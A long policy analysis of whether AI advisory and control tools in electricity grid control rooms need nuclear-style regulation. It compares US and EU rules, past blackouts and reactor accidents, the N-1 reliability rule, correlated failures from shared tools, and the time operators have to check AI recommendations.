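NERC gave the fullest statement of the case for leaving decisions to operators in a November 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. In a passage that the American Public Power Association quoted, NERC began by noting that the bulk power system is becoming more complex while research and commercial products multiply. It held that the tools should help operators cope with that complexity but leave the decisions to them.

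The paper advises companies to train operators in the tools they will use and acknowledges that approval can turn into habitual button-pressing. This concession matters because the position depends on approval being a real decision. Ordinary training may not prevent the habit, since a year of good recommendations is likely to leave a stronger impression than a course on the tool's limits.

NERC's survey for the paper drew 47 responses. On an adoption scale from 0 to 5, load forecasting averaged 2.83, while writing switching orders averaged 1.08. Switching orders are the step-by-step instructions for taking equipment out of service and putting it back, and a mistake in one can energise a line while people are working on it. A poor day-ahead forecast usually leaves time to correct it. So companies had gone furthest with a use where mistakes are easier to fix, as one would expect if they felt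 responsible for the consequences. They may also have started with forecasting because it is an old statistical problem with plenty of data.

In the survey, 47 per cent of respondents disagreed that they would know when a tool was giving a bad answer, which is the most awkward result for NERC's own position. That is only 22 people if everyone answered the question, and few of them can have had much experience with the newer tools when they responded in 2024. The figure can't support a precise estimate of how many operators would miss an error, but it does show that the doubt was common inside the industry, among people with no obvious reason to favour stricter regulation.

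Other work from the same year also suggests that the industry is more interested in AI than committed to it. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024) reports a survey of about 110 experts, just over half of them from system operators and utilities and the rest from suppliers and universities. All of them used or developed machine learning for grid operation, yet only 63 per cent considered it important for operating the power system. Half described scattered interest across several departments. A working group of CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, finished a study of AI in network control in mid-2024. The group hoped that AI tools would relieve data overload and the growing mental load on operators, which is a reason to want the tools in the control room even if they are imperfect.

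### What grid companies were using by 2026

The surveys are two years old, and AI use has grown since then. Most of the growth that grid companies describe publicly is still in forecasting, planning and paperwork, with people making the operating decisions.

PJM, which runs the grid across all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, held a summit on AI in October 2026. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Khan (2026), PJM's chief strategy officer, said the company was not talking about running the grid autonomously and that "the discretion of the operator is more important than ever". Khan listed outage planning, forecasting, operator training and checks on whether power plants follow their instructions as things AI could improve. The tool PJM already used, Google's HyperQ, reviews applications from power plants that want to connect to the grid, checking,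 for instance, whether a developer has proved its right to use the land. An error there could delay a project but wouldn't trip a line. PJM had also been cautious earlier, when *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described the technology's potential as enormous but unlikely to arrive overnight.

ERCOT has gone further in forecasting. Its 2025 white paper describes two tools in use, one that predicts how much energy the state's batteries hold and another that predicts the demand of large flexible customers. Both update hourly and forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead. Their main forecast averages the results of seven kinds of model, and a separate neural network helps with some extreme weather. Averaging gives modest protection against an error in one model, but all seven can miss something absent from the historical data. ERCOT was also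 developing a tool to find the errors behind strange market prices. Its existing rule-based checks had missed some of these errors for more than six months.

ERCOT discusses more ambitious uses only as possibilities, including a language model that would read grid measurements and recommend emergency actions such as cutting off customers' power. It attributes slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining what models do, and also mentions incomplete data and a shortage of staff with machine-learning skills. Its more recent work with MIT, which Walton (2026) describes in *Machine Learning Curves*, applies machine learning to planning new grid connections rather than to real-time operations.

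California's grid operator, CAISO, has piloted generative AI to help staff review requests to take equipment out of service. It receives hundreds of these requests a day, and staff have to check each one against operating procedures, past outages and the condition of the network. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes Genie, a set of AI agents that the software company OATI built for this work. One agent picks out key terms in a request and flags discrepancies, another finds similar past outages, and others compile nightly summaries. Genie passes recommendations to the operators, who process the requests.

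OATI consulted more than 200 CAISO staff before building the system, and in July 2025 operators were testing its four agents one at a time, because a fault is easier to trace in one agent than in four working together. The company hoped to connect Genie to CAISO's outage software by that December. California ISO's *2025 year in review* (2025) lists the pilot among its control-centre upgrades, and *Here, at last*, DISTRIBUTECH's description of a 2026 conference session, promises lessons from deploying it in an operating environment. CAISO's first measure of success was the time Genie saved, which is a sensible business measure but doesn't show whether faster reviews miss more conflicts between outages. To find that out, CAISO would have to compare the errors that operators catch with and without the tool.

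Through its Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy is also funding AI to support operators' decisions in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026). If these projects succeed, AI will advise on the decisions where mistakes are hardest to undo, and the reassuring record of forecasting tools will be less relevant.

### What NERC and FERC have regulated

NERC and FERC appear to have issued no reliability standard specifically for AI as a control-room tool. Much of NERC's AI-related work in 2026 concerns data centres, whose sudden changes in demand can disturb the grid. *Reliability Compliance Update*, a PJM presentation (Mali, 2026), describes a NERC project to write standards for these "computational loads". Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* covers voluntary advice on the same problem and NERC's plan to file binding requirements with FERC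 by the end of 2026. Those rules will apply to a data centre whether it trains language models or mines cryptocurrency, and they do not address whether an operator may trust a model's advice.

The existing rules closest to covering AI software are NERC's cyber-security standards. In March 2026 FERC (2026) approved 11 revised standards that let companies use virtualization, which means running several separate software systems on the same physical computers. The standards also require companies to record and authorise changes to the software on their more important control systems. This is a form of change control, but it is concerned with security, so a model update could pass every check for tampering and still give worse advice in an ice storm.

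The cyber-security standards also leave many advisory tools outside their strictest requirements. They focus on equipment whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. Software that opens breakers meets that test, while a program that helps schedule next month's maintenance generally does not. This resembles the graded approach in nuclear regulation, but it depends on how soon harm could follow and only a little on how much an operator relies on the tool.

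Kroposki (2025), in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a presentation from the US government's National Laboratory of the Rockies, notes that security rules currently allow no cloud services for a control room's most sensitive systems. The laboratory is therefore designing its assistant to run on a company's own computers. This has a useful side effect, because a supplier can't quietly replace a model on the customer's premises the way it can replace one in the cloud. ERCOT, however, regards the restriction as a barrier to machine learning and suggests that NERC may need to revise its definitions. If NERC relaxes the rule, it will also remove this unintended safeguard.

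Voluntary guidance goes further than the standards. In *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*, Wills summarises the US cyber-security agency's advice to companies that put AI into industrial control systems. The agency wants them to understand the technology, consider whether a use justifies its risks, establish governance, and build in human oversight and a way for the system to fail safely. Following this advice would address many of the worries about AI in control rooms, but NERC's auditors can't penalise a company for ignoring it.

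### When the operator cannot judge the advice

The most serious objection to leaving decisions with certified operators is that an operator who can't judge a tool's output has the final say only in name. That operator has the authority to approve every recommendation or none, but neither would be an informed decision.

This worry is more pressing because NERC itself told the Department of Energy, in its April 2024 *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, that AI tools would let less experienced operators perform the tasks of senior ones. That is attractive when skilled staff are scarce, but senior operators are valuable partly because working through many storms has taught them to sense when a plausible plan is wrong. If a company uses AI to replace that experience, it leaves the final decision to the person least able to overrule the machine. NERC called its views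 on AI's uses preliminary, and it drew its list of applications partly from a 2016 slide deck and AI-generated text. Still, NERC now expects operators to supervise AI while hoping that AI will reduce the experience they need.

An alarm assistant in Kroposki's presentation illustrates what approval could involve. A storm can set off 1,000 alarms an hour. In the example, lines at several substations appear to be down and measurements have stopped arriving. The assistant proposes restarting a communications link, then rerunning a calculation because lines seem overloaded, then changing power plants' output because the grid's frequency is falling. The operator answers yes or no to each proposal.

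The three questions look alike, but a needless restart of a link does little harm, while a mistaken change in generation could make the emergency worse. The third answer also depends on the first, because a calculation made with missing measurements may show overloads that don't exist. An operator who has just correctly said yes twice has to recognise that the third request needs much more thought. Experiments on human review are needed to measure how often people manage this under pressure, because having a yes-or-no prompt doesn't show that they do.

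Poor records make the problem worse. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026), one expert said that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. After an accident, such a utility can pay a fine but may be unable to learn from what happened or warn its neighbours. A headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York officials who audited AI use at utilities also pointed to a risk in "growing dependency" on it.

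Standards based on results can also miss bad decisions that happen to cause no harm. Suppose an operator accepts a bad switching plan on a mild spring day, when the network has plenty of spare capacity. Nothing overloads, the company violates no standard, and no auditor has a reason to look. The same plan in August could black out a city. Reactor regulators pay attention to near misses like this because serious accidents are too rare to learn from, whereas the grid's penalties apply only after someone has crossed a limit.

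### How defenders can reply

Defenders can answer that operators can check a model's advice without understanding the model. For many grid decisions, they can test the advice in a conventional power-flow program, which calculates flows from the physics of the network. An operator can enter a proposed switching sequence, check the resulting flows, and then simulate the loss of each major line. If the plan would leave any equipment overloaded, the operator rejects it.

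The national laboratory designed its assistant, eGridGPT, on this principle. It combines a language model with separate simulations on a digital twin of the grid. The language model can propose options freely because the simulations expose the physically bad ones before the operator receives a recommendation. One intended use is to run 1,000 outage scenarios in half an hour.

This reply is convincing for switching plans if the check is truly separate. If a meter is wrong or the network model still includes a line that has gone out of service, as MISO's did in 2003, the AI and the simulation may make the same mistake, so the check would miss it. Forecasts are harder to check because no power-flow program can be used today to verify tomorrow evening's wind forecast. The operator has to rely on the model's record in similar weather, compare its forecast with others, and hold power plants in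 reserve in case it is wrong. These steps manage the error without detecting it, as grid companies have long done with human forecasts.

Their second reply is that a licence wouldn't make the model any easier to understand. An operator could pass a government exam on the tool's purpose, its common faults and how to turn it off, and still be unable to see why it recommended one line over another. Opacity is a fault in the software, so testing the software or restricting its use addresses it more directly than another exam for the operator. This seems right, and it is the best reason to doubt that personal licensing should come first. It doesn't show that the present rules are enough, since they don't require independent testing of the software either.

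Defenders can also point to the industry's own restraint. Wilden reports that uneven or unauditable output is holding back wider use of AI at utilities, and ERCOT gives a similar reason for its slow progress. Accountability is working as it should when companies that must answer for the results decline to use tools they can't explain. But the restraint may not last, because some of it comes from poor data, cost and a lack of trained staff. As those obstacles shrink, a company may adopt a tool it still can't explain because neighbouring companies are saving money with one.

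The case for existing rules is good where the operator has an independent way to check the advice and enough time to use it, and much weaker elsewhere. A company could apply that distinction without any new licence. It could let operators use AI-written switching plans only after a conventional simulation, keep a record of the tool's inputs and recommendations, and forbid one-click approval of actions that nobody can check in time. NERC could make those practices a standard and enforce it through its existing audits. The operator would still decide, but the company would have to show that the operator had exercised judgment and not simply approved the tool's recommendation.

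### The European Union's approach

The EU has kept the human decision-maker and added legal duties for the software. Its AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. The Act's explanatory text describes such components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. A model that detects dangerous overloads and recommends how to relieve them could well qualify, while an ordinary demand forecast probably would not.

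Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data, build in automatic logging, and test for accuracy and robustness. They must also design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override it or switch it off. The company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The logging requirement would help with the problem of missing records at American utilities. The design requirements matter because an operator's right to refuse advice is of little use if the tool makes refusal impractical.

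These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law, moves the date to 2 December 2027. Even then, the supplier of an electricity tool will assess its own product. The Act will not require an outside laboratory or government agency to approve the tool before a control room uses it, and it creates no personal licence for the operator.

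## Whether the consequences of failure are comparable

The NRC's graded approach and the EU's high-risk category both tie the strictness of the rules to the harm a failure could do. To apply this principle to grid AI, a regulator has to compare the worst possible reactor accident with the worst possible grid failure. A reactor accident can make land unusable for decades, while a blackout affects many more people but usually ends within days.

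### What a reactor accident can do

If a reactor loses its cooling for long enough, the fuel melts, and if the barriers around the fuel also fail, radioactive material escapes. The harm has varied enormously between accidents. At Three Mile Island, the owner lost a reactor that had been in commercial service for about three months, but little radiation escaped. At Chernobyl, an explosion and fire spread contamination across much of Europe. About 30 plant workers and firefighters died within months, Soviet authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people that year, and most of the zone around the plant is still closed. Estimates of the eventual cancer deaths range from about 4,000 to tens of thousands.

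Fukushima Daiichi, where three reactors melted down in Japan in 2011, is a better guide than Chernobyl to what could happen in the United States, because Chernobyl lacked the heavy containment structure that American reactors have. Radiation from Fukushima has killed few people, if any. But more than 150,000 people left their homes, about 2,000 died from the strain of the evacuation and its aftermath, and parts of the area remain closed. The Japanese government estimates the cost at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion.

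### The 2003 blackout

The North American blackout of August 2003 began because FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had let trees grow too close to its high-voltage lines. Three large lines touched the trees and disconnected, one after another. Their power shifted onto smaller lines around Cleveland and Akron, which then overloaded. After a fourth large line disconnected, operators had little or no chance of stopping the cascade.

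FirstEnergy's operators could have acted earlier if they had known about the lost lines, but the company's alarm software had already failed. According to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the company's computer staff noticed a server failure 40 minutes after the alarms stopped. They restarted the system without checking that the alarms worked, and they didn't tell the operators. The operators went more than 90 minutes without an alarm before they suspected a problem, on a day when they would normally have received scores of them. MISO, which should have caught the problem from outside, was having trouble with its state estimator.

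NERC listed nine causes of the 2003 blackout and judged that removing any one of them could have prevented it. Software therefore played an important part, but so did inadequate tree trimming. NERC blamed FirstEnergy for having no way to detect an alarm processor failure and no procedure for telling operators about one, rather than counting the failure itself as a cause. A company that installs an AI tool could make the same two mistakes.

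The blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts of demand, and some parts of the United States waited four days for power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reports estimates of the American cost from $4 billion to $10 billion, a range that includes the $6 billion Apt and colleagues used. Canada lost 18.9 million hours of work, and parts of Ontario had rolling power cuts for more than a week.

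Anderson and Bell (2012) used records from 1987 to 2005 to estimate how many deaths the blackout caused in New York City, allowing for weather, season and long-term trends. Accidental deaths rose by 122 per cent and deaths from disease by 25 per cent, or about 90 extra deaths in total. The city had only about a sixth of the people in the affected area, so the full toll was probably higher.

### The 2025 Iberian blackout

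On April 28, 2025, about 55 million people, nearly everyone in mainland Spain and Portugal, lost power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from the association of European transmission operators, identifies several interacting causes and describes the blackout as the first of its kind because the voltage was too high. Earlier blackouts had usually involved low voltage.

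Voltage depends on reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Coils absorb reactive power and lower the voltage, while capacitors supply it and raise the voltage. A long transmission line acts more like a capacitor when it carries little current, so its voltage tends to rise. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so each area needs its own equipment to control it.

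About half an hour before the collapse, power started to swing back and forth across the network. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) describes two episodes. The controls of an unnamed wind or solar plant caused the first, and the second was a familiar pattern in which generators in Spain and Portugal swing against those in eastern Europe. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, reconnected ten lines, cut exports to France and switched off some shunt reactors (large coils that hold the voltage down, not nuclear reactors). The swings died away, but the lines now carried less current, and the voltage rose.

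Then power plants began to disconnect. Many had protective settings that did not match the rules or the needs of the grid, and some disconnected while the voltage on the transmission network was still within its legal limit. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power and reduced the load on the lines, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. Red Eléctrica had few ways to stop the rise. Only ten conventional plants were controlling voltage, fewer than usual, and several absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Spain's wind and solar plants ran at a fixed ratio of reactive to useful power, so they did not respond to the voltage. Staff had to switch the remaining shunt reactors by hand, and Power Magazine reports that they did not have time.

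ENTSO-E's list of causes includes automatic equipment that did the wrong thing, but not AI or a breakdown of control-room software. When the grid's frequency fell, automatic systems cut off customers, which is the correct response to a shortage of generation. Here it removed demand that had been absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further. Bialek notes that blocking those systems would not have saved the grid. They are still a warning about active control by AI, because a system built for common emergencies can make a rare one worse.

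The operators also had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied, pv magazine reports. Red Eléctrica (2025) said its daily calculations always assumed plants would meet their obligations. An AI tool that relied on the same assumption would have overestimated the available voltage control too.

Stricter personal licensing probably would not have helped in Spain. The operators followed a protocol that Red Eléctrica shared with its French counterpart. Following it stopped the swings, and the voltage was still within its permitted range afterwards. An operator with a nuclear-style licence would have learned the same protocol and probably followed it. A review of the protocol, or an inspection of the plants' protective settings, would have been more likely to find the weakness. This favours oversight of companies and equipment over another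 examination for individuals.

Portugal had its power back within 12 hours and Spain within 16. Company claims show only part of the cost. Euro Weekly News' *Spain’s 2025 blackout one year on* (2026) reports that the oil company Repsol planned to seek about €125 million for damage to its refinery business, and that a group of other industrial firms estimated their losses at about €25 million.

Officials attributed eight deaths to the 2025 Iberian blackout, half of them to fumes or fires from substitute sources of light, heat or power. The wider toll is less certain. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) used records from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died without the blackout. Spain had about 167 more deaths than predicted over the three days from April 28 (95 per cent credible interval 28 to 300), and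 women aged 85 and over made up more than half of the excess. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reported an earlier estimate of 147 excess deaths from Spain's mortality monitoring system, with an interval that included zero.

Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess deaths in Portugal, or in Spain over the whole week. The blackout may have brought forward the deaths of very frail people by a few days, or ordinary variation may have hidden the effect over the longer period. They also suggest that mild weather kept the number of deaths down. New York's 90 deaths occurred in August, in a city with about a sixth of Spain's population.

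### Rare and lasting, or frequent and brief

Critics of nuclear-style rules can fairly say that neither blackout forced people to abandon a town. Most power plants and lines were ready to run again within hours or days because protective equipment had disconnected them before they were damaged. A blackout is partly the result of safety equipment working, whereas a meltdown happens when it fails. Fukushima also cost at least ten times the highest estimate of the 2003 blackout's cost to the United States. Rules designed to prevent a loss of that size look disproportionate for a tool whose worst failure would leave people without power for a day or two.

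This argument depends on protective equipment working and the weather being mild. In NRC's *Briefing on Grid Stability and Offsite Power Issues* (2005), FERC's head of reliability, Joseph McClelland, said that some grid components take well over a year to manufacture. A failure that destroyed several of them could cause a blackout far longer than any recent one. Cold or heat can also make a short outage deadly. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, when ERCOT had to order prolonged power cuts, the state counted 246 storm deaths. ERCOT's managers said afterwards that the grid had come within minutes of a total collapse that could have lasted weeks.

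Supporters of stricter rules can also point to how often grids fail. Cascading failures blacked out large parts of North America in 1965, 1996 and 2003, and the causes of the last were "strikingly similar" to those of earlier outages, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006). Smaller failures happen in between, such as the August 2019 disturbance on Britain's grid, described in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, which cut off more than a million customers for nearly an hour. Europe's record is better, and its energy regulators' agency, ACER, describes large blackouts there as rare. No American power reactor has caused a release on the scale of Fukushima's, so in the United States blackouts have almost certainly killed more people than reactor accidents have.

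That record can't settle the matter. Reactors had strict oversight while the grid had only voluntary standards until 2007, so reactors should have the better record if nuclear oversight works. The critics are right that the worst single accident at a reactor costs more and has longer-lasting effects than the worst one on the grid. But their argument is compatible with strict rules for the few grid tools that could cause or prolong a very large blackout, particularly in extreme weather.

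### When a blackout reaches a reactor

A blackout can also raise the risk of a nuclear accident. Reactors draw power from the grid to run the pumps that cool the fuel after a shutdown. If that supply fails, diesel generators have to start. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut the plant's connection to the grid, a tsunami flooded the generators, and the fuel overheated.

The 2003 blackout shut down nine American nuclear plants, according to a FERC official's slides in NRC's *Briefing on Grid Stability and Offsite Power Issues* (2004). None had a serious accident, because their backup power worked. The slides also describe the grid's reliance on nuclear plants for energy and voltage support. By 2005, NERC was drafting a standard, now in force, to make transmission operators learn each plant's voltage and frequency needs and run the network to meet them, even if the plant suddenly shut down.

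American reactors rarely lose outside power because of the grid. *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events 2023 Update* (Johnson and Ma, 2024) covers losses of outside power at US plants, excluding those in which a running reactor did not shut down. For 2009 to 2023, it estimates about 0.0055 grid-related losses per reactor per year of operation, or one in roughly 180 years for a single reactor. The rate fell over the last ten of those years. Power returned after an average of about 3.6 hours in grid-related cases, compared with more than 44 hours in weather-related ones.

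For bad AI advice to lead to a meltdown, it would have to cause a blackout near a reactor, the diesel generators would have to fail, and the crew would have to run out of other ways to cool the fuel before power came back. This long chain of failures still matters because one blackout can force many reactors onto backup power at once, and because Johnson and Ma report that losses of outside power can account for most of the risk from internal events at some plants. The risk supports special care with AI tools that manage voltage near nuclear plants or recommend which areas to reconnect first after a blackout, but it does little to justify nuclear-style rules for every tool in the control room.

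### The N-1 rule

Grid engineers assume that equipment will fail. Under the N-1 rule, operators must run the network so that the loss of any one component, such as a line, a transformer or a generator, would leave everything else within its limits. For lines, the check is that

|fₗ + dₗₖ fₖ| ≤ Fₗ

for every remaining line *l* and every line *k* that might be lost. Here fₗ and fₖ are the present flows, dₗₖ is the share of line *k*'s flow that would shift onto line *l*, and Fₗ is the most that line *l* can carry in an emergency.

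Suppose three identical lines connect two regions, and each can carry 300 megawatts in an emergency. Together they could carry 900, but the N-1 rule limits them to 600, or 200 each. If one line fails, half of its 200 megawatts shifts onto each of the others, which then carry 300 and stay within their limits. But the network is no longer secure, because if a second line failed, the third would have to carry 600 megawatts, twice its limit. The operators therefore have to reduce the transfer to 300 megawatts before another line fails.

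NERC found that after the first of three FirstEnergy lines failed in 2003, a shutdown of the Perry nuclear plant would have pushed at least one line past its emergency limit. FirstEnergy's operators didn't know about the lost line, so they did nothing to make the network secure again.

The rule works because two unrelated failures seldom happen close together. Operators plan for some obvious exceptions, such as two circuits on the same towers, but they can't plan for every combination. The rule fails when a single cause disables several components. NERC called the failures of FirstEnergy's three lines "common mode failures" because the company's neglect of its trees had made all three lines likely to fail on a hot day. If the trees had been properly cut, the chance of losing those lines by coincidence within half an hour in calm weather would have been extremely small.

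Software settings can have the same effect. In July 2024 a fault on one transmission line in Northern Virginia led 60 data centres to suddenly drop 1,500 megawatts of demand. Power Magazine also reports that NERC found the grid had unexpectedly lost more than 15,000 megawatts of generation across ten events since 2016. NERC also found that 66 per cent of generator owners used protective settings that limit the ability of inverters, the electronics that link solar plants, batteries and many wind farms to the grid, to stay connected through a disturbance. No AI was involved, but similar settings in many places turned small faults into large losses of generation or demand.

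### One tool in ten control rooms

An AI tool shared by many companies could defeat the N-1 rule in the same way. If the model underestimates the flows on icy lines, every control room that uses it may run its network too close to the limit in the same storm. Each network would then fail the N-1 test while its operators believed it passed.

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much sharing matters. Ten control rooms face the same rare event, and each relies on an AI tool that has a 1 per cent chance of giving bad advice during the event. If the advice is bad, the operator misses the mistake 10 per cent of the time. The chance that any particular room acts on bad advice is therefore 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent.

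If the ten rooms use independent tools, the chance that two or more go wrong together is

1 − 0.999¹⁰ − 10 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹ ≈ 0.0045%.

If they share one tool, a single error reaches all ten operators at once. The chance of bad advice is still 1 per cent, but now every operator has to catch it, and the result is

0.01 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹) ≈ 0.26%.

Sharing the tool makes a joint failure about 59 times more likely.

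| Chance in one rare event | Ten independent tools | One shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| At least one room acts on bad advice | 1.0% | 0.65% |
| Two or more rooms do | 0.0045% | 0.26% |
| Three or more rooms do | 0.000012% | 0.07% |

The average number of rooms that go wrong is the same in both columns. The shared tool makes it less likely that at least one room goes wrong, so a company that looked only at its own record would see no reason to worry. The extra danger is in the lower rows, where several neighbours fail together, and it grows quickly with the number of rooms. To bring the shared tool's 0.26 per cent down to the level of the independent tools, operators would have to cut the share of its errors they miss from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent.

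Real control rooms would not match these assumptions. Neighbouring rooms run different networks, so a shared model may fail in three rooms and work in the other seven, and an operator who notices something odd can phone the others. These differences would make the shared tool safer than calculated. But independent products may share weaknesses if their suppliers trained them on the same weather records or built them on the same underlying model. Operators may also fail together. If all ten had the same training and reacted identically, the chance of a joint failure would fall to 0.1 per cent, but it would affect all ten rooms at once.

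### Which AI uses come near the nuclear end

AI uses come closest to nuclear consequences when one error could push several parts of the grid beyond their limits before people could correct it. Active control over a wide area carries this risk, especially if the same model changes the output of many plants or switches lines in several companies' networks. So does advice on cutting off customers in an emergency, because a wrong answer could black out people needlessly or let a cascade spread. Tools that guide restoration come close, since a mistake could prolong a blackout in dangerous weather or delay the return of power to a reactor. Even in these uses, a failure would fall short of a reactor's worst case unless it damaged equipment that takes months to replace or contributed to a nuclear accident.

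Tools that summarise or filter alarms deserve more concern than their role suggests, even though they do not operate equipment and may not make recommendations. The 2003 blackout affected 50 million people, and one of its necessary causes was that FirstEnergy had no way to detect that its alarms had stopped. An AI filter that hides the one important alarm among a thousand could leave operators just as unaware, without showing an error message.

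Forecasting errors are usually less dangerous, because operators can cover a shortfall with reserves or power from neighbouring grids or, at worst, order short, controlled power cuts. The risk is greater when a whole region uses the same forecast, because neighbouring grids may be short of power at the same time.

The consequences of failure are much less like those of a nuclear accident for CAISO's outage assistant, PJM's tool for reviewing connection applications, and chatbots that search procedures. Their output normally goes through other people and other checks before it affects the grid, so strict licensing would be hard to justify.

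A tool can move up this scale without changes to its code. A switching adviser at one utility can usually do only local damage, but the same adviser at ten neighbouring utilities could cause failures that the N-1 rule does not cover. A regulator that assessed each installation separately would classify all ten as local risks, so it would also need to know how many control rooms use the same model.

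## Whether grid operators have time for nuclear-style checks

Reactor operators follow written procedures for important actions, often while a colleague checks each step. A similar check for AI in grid control would have a second qualified person review a tool's recommendation before anyone acts on it. Grid operators have time for that when trouble develops over days, but not when it develops in less than a second.

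### How reactors buy time

In the first seconds of a reactor accident, automatic systems respond before the crew makes such checks. If sensors detect a dangerous condition, such as a loss of coolant flow, the protection system releases the control rods, which stop the chain reaction within a few seconds. Emergency pumps and valves also operate automatically. The crew then confirms that the equipment has worked and starts the emergency procedures.

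Designers have to justify leaving any safety action to people. According to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of engineering standards, the American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets the minimum time that a plant's design must allow before the safety analysis can rely on an operator to act. Engineers also use it to decide whether they can leave an action to the operator or must automate it or redesign the system. These times are design margins, not deadlines for the crew. Germany's simpler rule is that a plant should need no manual safety action for the first 30 minutes. Westinghouse's AP1000, two of which run at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, can cool its fuel for 72 hours without an operator or outside power.

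When a crew is in serious doubt, it can shut the reactor down. The fuel still gives off heat, but less and less of it. A reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power produces roughly 180 just after shutdown, 30 an hour later and 13 the next day. If the pumps keep running, the reactor gets easier to cool while the crew decides what to do.

Extra time doesn't guarantee a good decision. At Three Mile Island, the reactor shut down automatically within about ten seconds of the first fault. The operators misread their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling within five minutes, and took more than two hours to close off the leak.

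### Why a grid can't simply shut down

When grid operators cut off customers to prevent a blackout, they cause an outage themselves. Investigators of the 2003 blackout concluded that disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron could have stopped the cascade, which eventually cut off 61,800 megawatts. To do that, an operator would have had to deliberately black out parts of both cities based on a prediction that waiting would be worse.

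Operators can't pause the grid while they consider the question either, because supply and demand have to match continuously. If a power plant fails, the remaining generators make up the difference from the energy in their spinning parts. They slow down as they do so, and the grid's frequency falls at a rate of

df/dt = −f₀ΔP / 2E

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the missing power, and E is the energy stored in the spinning machines. Suppose a medium-sized grid stores 200,000 megawatt-seconds and loses 2,000 megawatts of generation. Its frequency starts to fall by 0.3 hertz per second. In North America, automatic equipment commonly starts disconnecting customers at around 59.5 hertz, half a hertz below normal. Without any other response, this grid would get there in less than two seconds.

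When a large nuclear plant shuts itself down for safety, the network loses about 1,000 megawatts at once, which can start a grid emergency.

No single action is reliably safe on a grid in the way that inserting the control rods is in a reactor. Some ways of running a grid are still safer than others, as supporters of the nuclear comparison can point out. An operator who distrusts a tool can reduce the power flowing between regions, start extra generators or postpone maintenance. These precautions are useful when there is time for them, but they take minutes or hours, and a precaution against one danger can make another worse. In Spain in 2025, the steps that calmed power swings also raised the voltage.

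### From milliseconds to days

The fastest equipment on the grid is the protective relay, which detects a short circuit and signals a breaker to disconnect the line. On high-voltage lines, this usually takes about a tenth of a second. Over the next several seconds, generators and batteries respond automatically to any change in frequency. Automatic generation control adjusts power plants' output over the following minutes.

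People have a role in the next stage. NERC's *Disturbance Control Standard* requires a balancing authority that loses a large amount of generation to restore its balance within a recovery period, which NERC's glossary sets at 15 minutes. Operators can meet this deadline because they do much of the thinking beforehand. The balancing authority must work out the largest single loss it could suffer and prepare at least that much reserve. The deadline does not apply to a combination of losses larger than that, or in certain declared energy emergencies. The balancing authority must restore the reserve within a further 90 minutes.

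Operators also work from prepared responses when they have up to 30 minutes to correct a critical limit violation. NERC's *Transmission Operations* standard requires them to start an existing operating plan as soon as they find the violation.

Grid operators must already assess the grid every 30 minutes, which resembles a nuclear-style check. ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies under NERC, calls this a human assessment of what the state estimator and other tools report. According to its *Documenting Real-time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020), staff must still make the assessment if the tools fail. NERC's *TOP-001-3 R13 and IRO-008-2 R4 Real Time Assessments* gives guidance on how to do so even after a company loses its whole energy management system.

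The official definition is less clear about whether a human must be involved. The definition, as quoted in FERC and ERO Enterprise's *Real-time Assessments* (2021), describes an evaluation of present and possible future conditions, which a company may obtain through "internal systems" or "third-party services". A supplier could argue that its AI product meets that definition by itself. If NERC wants at least 48 human judgements a day from each control room, adding the word "human" to the rule would be safer.

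| Time available | What has to happen | Where AI could be used | Human review during the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a tenth of a second | Relays disconnect faulty equipment | Helping engineers choose relay settings in advance | None |
| Seconds | Generators respond to frequency, or automatic equipment cuts off customers | Emergency control by a trained model | None |
| Seconds to minutes | Automatic generation control adjusts plants | A trained model in the control loop | Supervision, with the option to switch it off |
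| Up to 15 minutes | Operators replace lost generation | Diagnosing alarms, choosing among prepared reserves | One operator, usually choosing from prepared options |
| Up to 30 minutes | Operators correct critical limit violations | Recommending switching or changes in generation | One operator, sometimes two |
| Hours to days | Staff schedule plants and maintenance | Forecasting, reviewing outage requests | Several people, with simulations |

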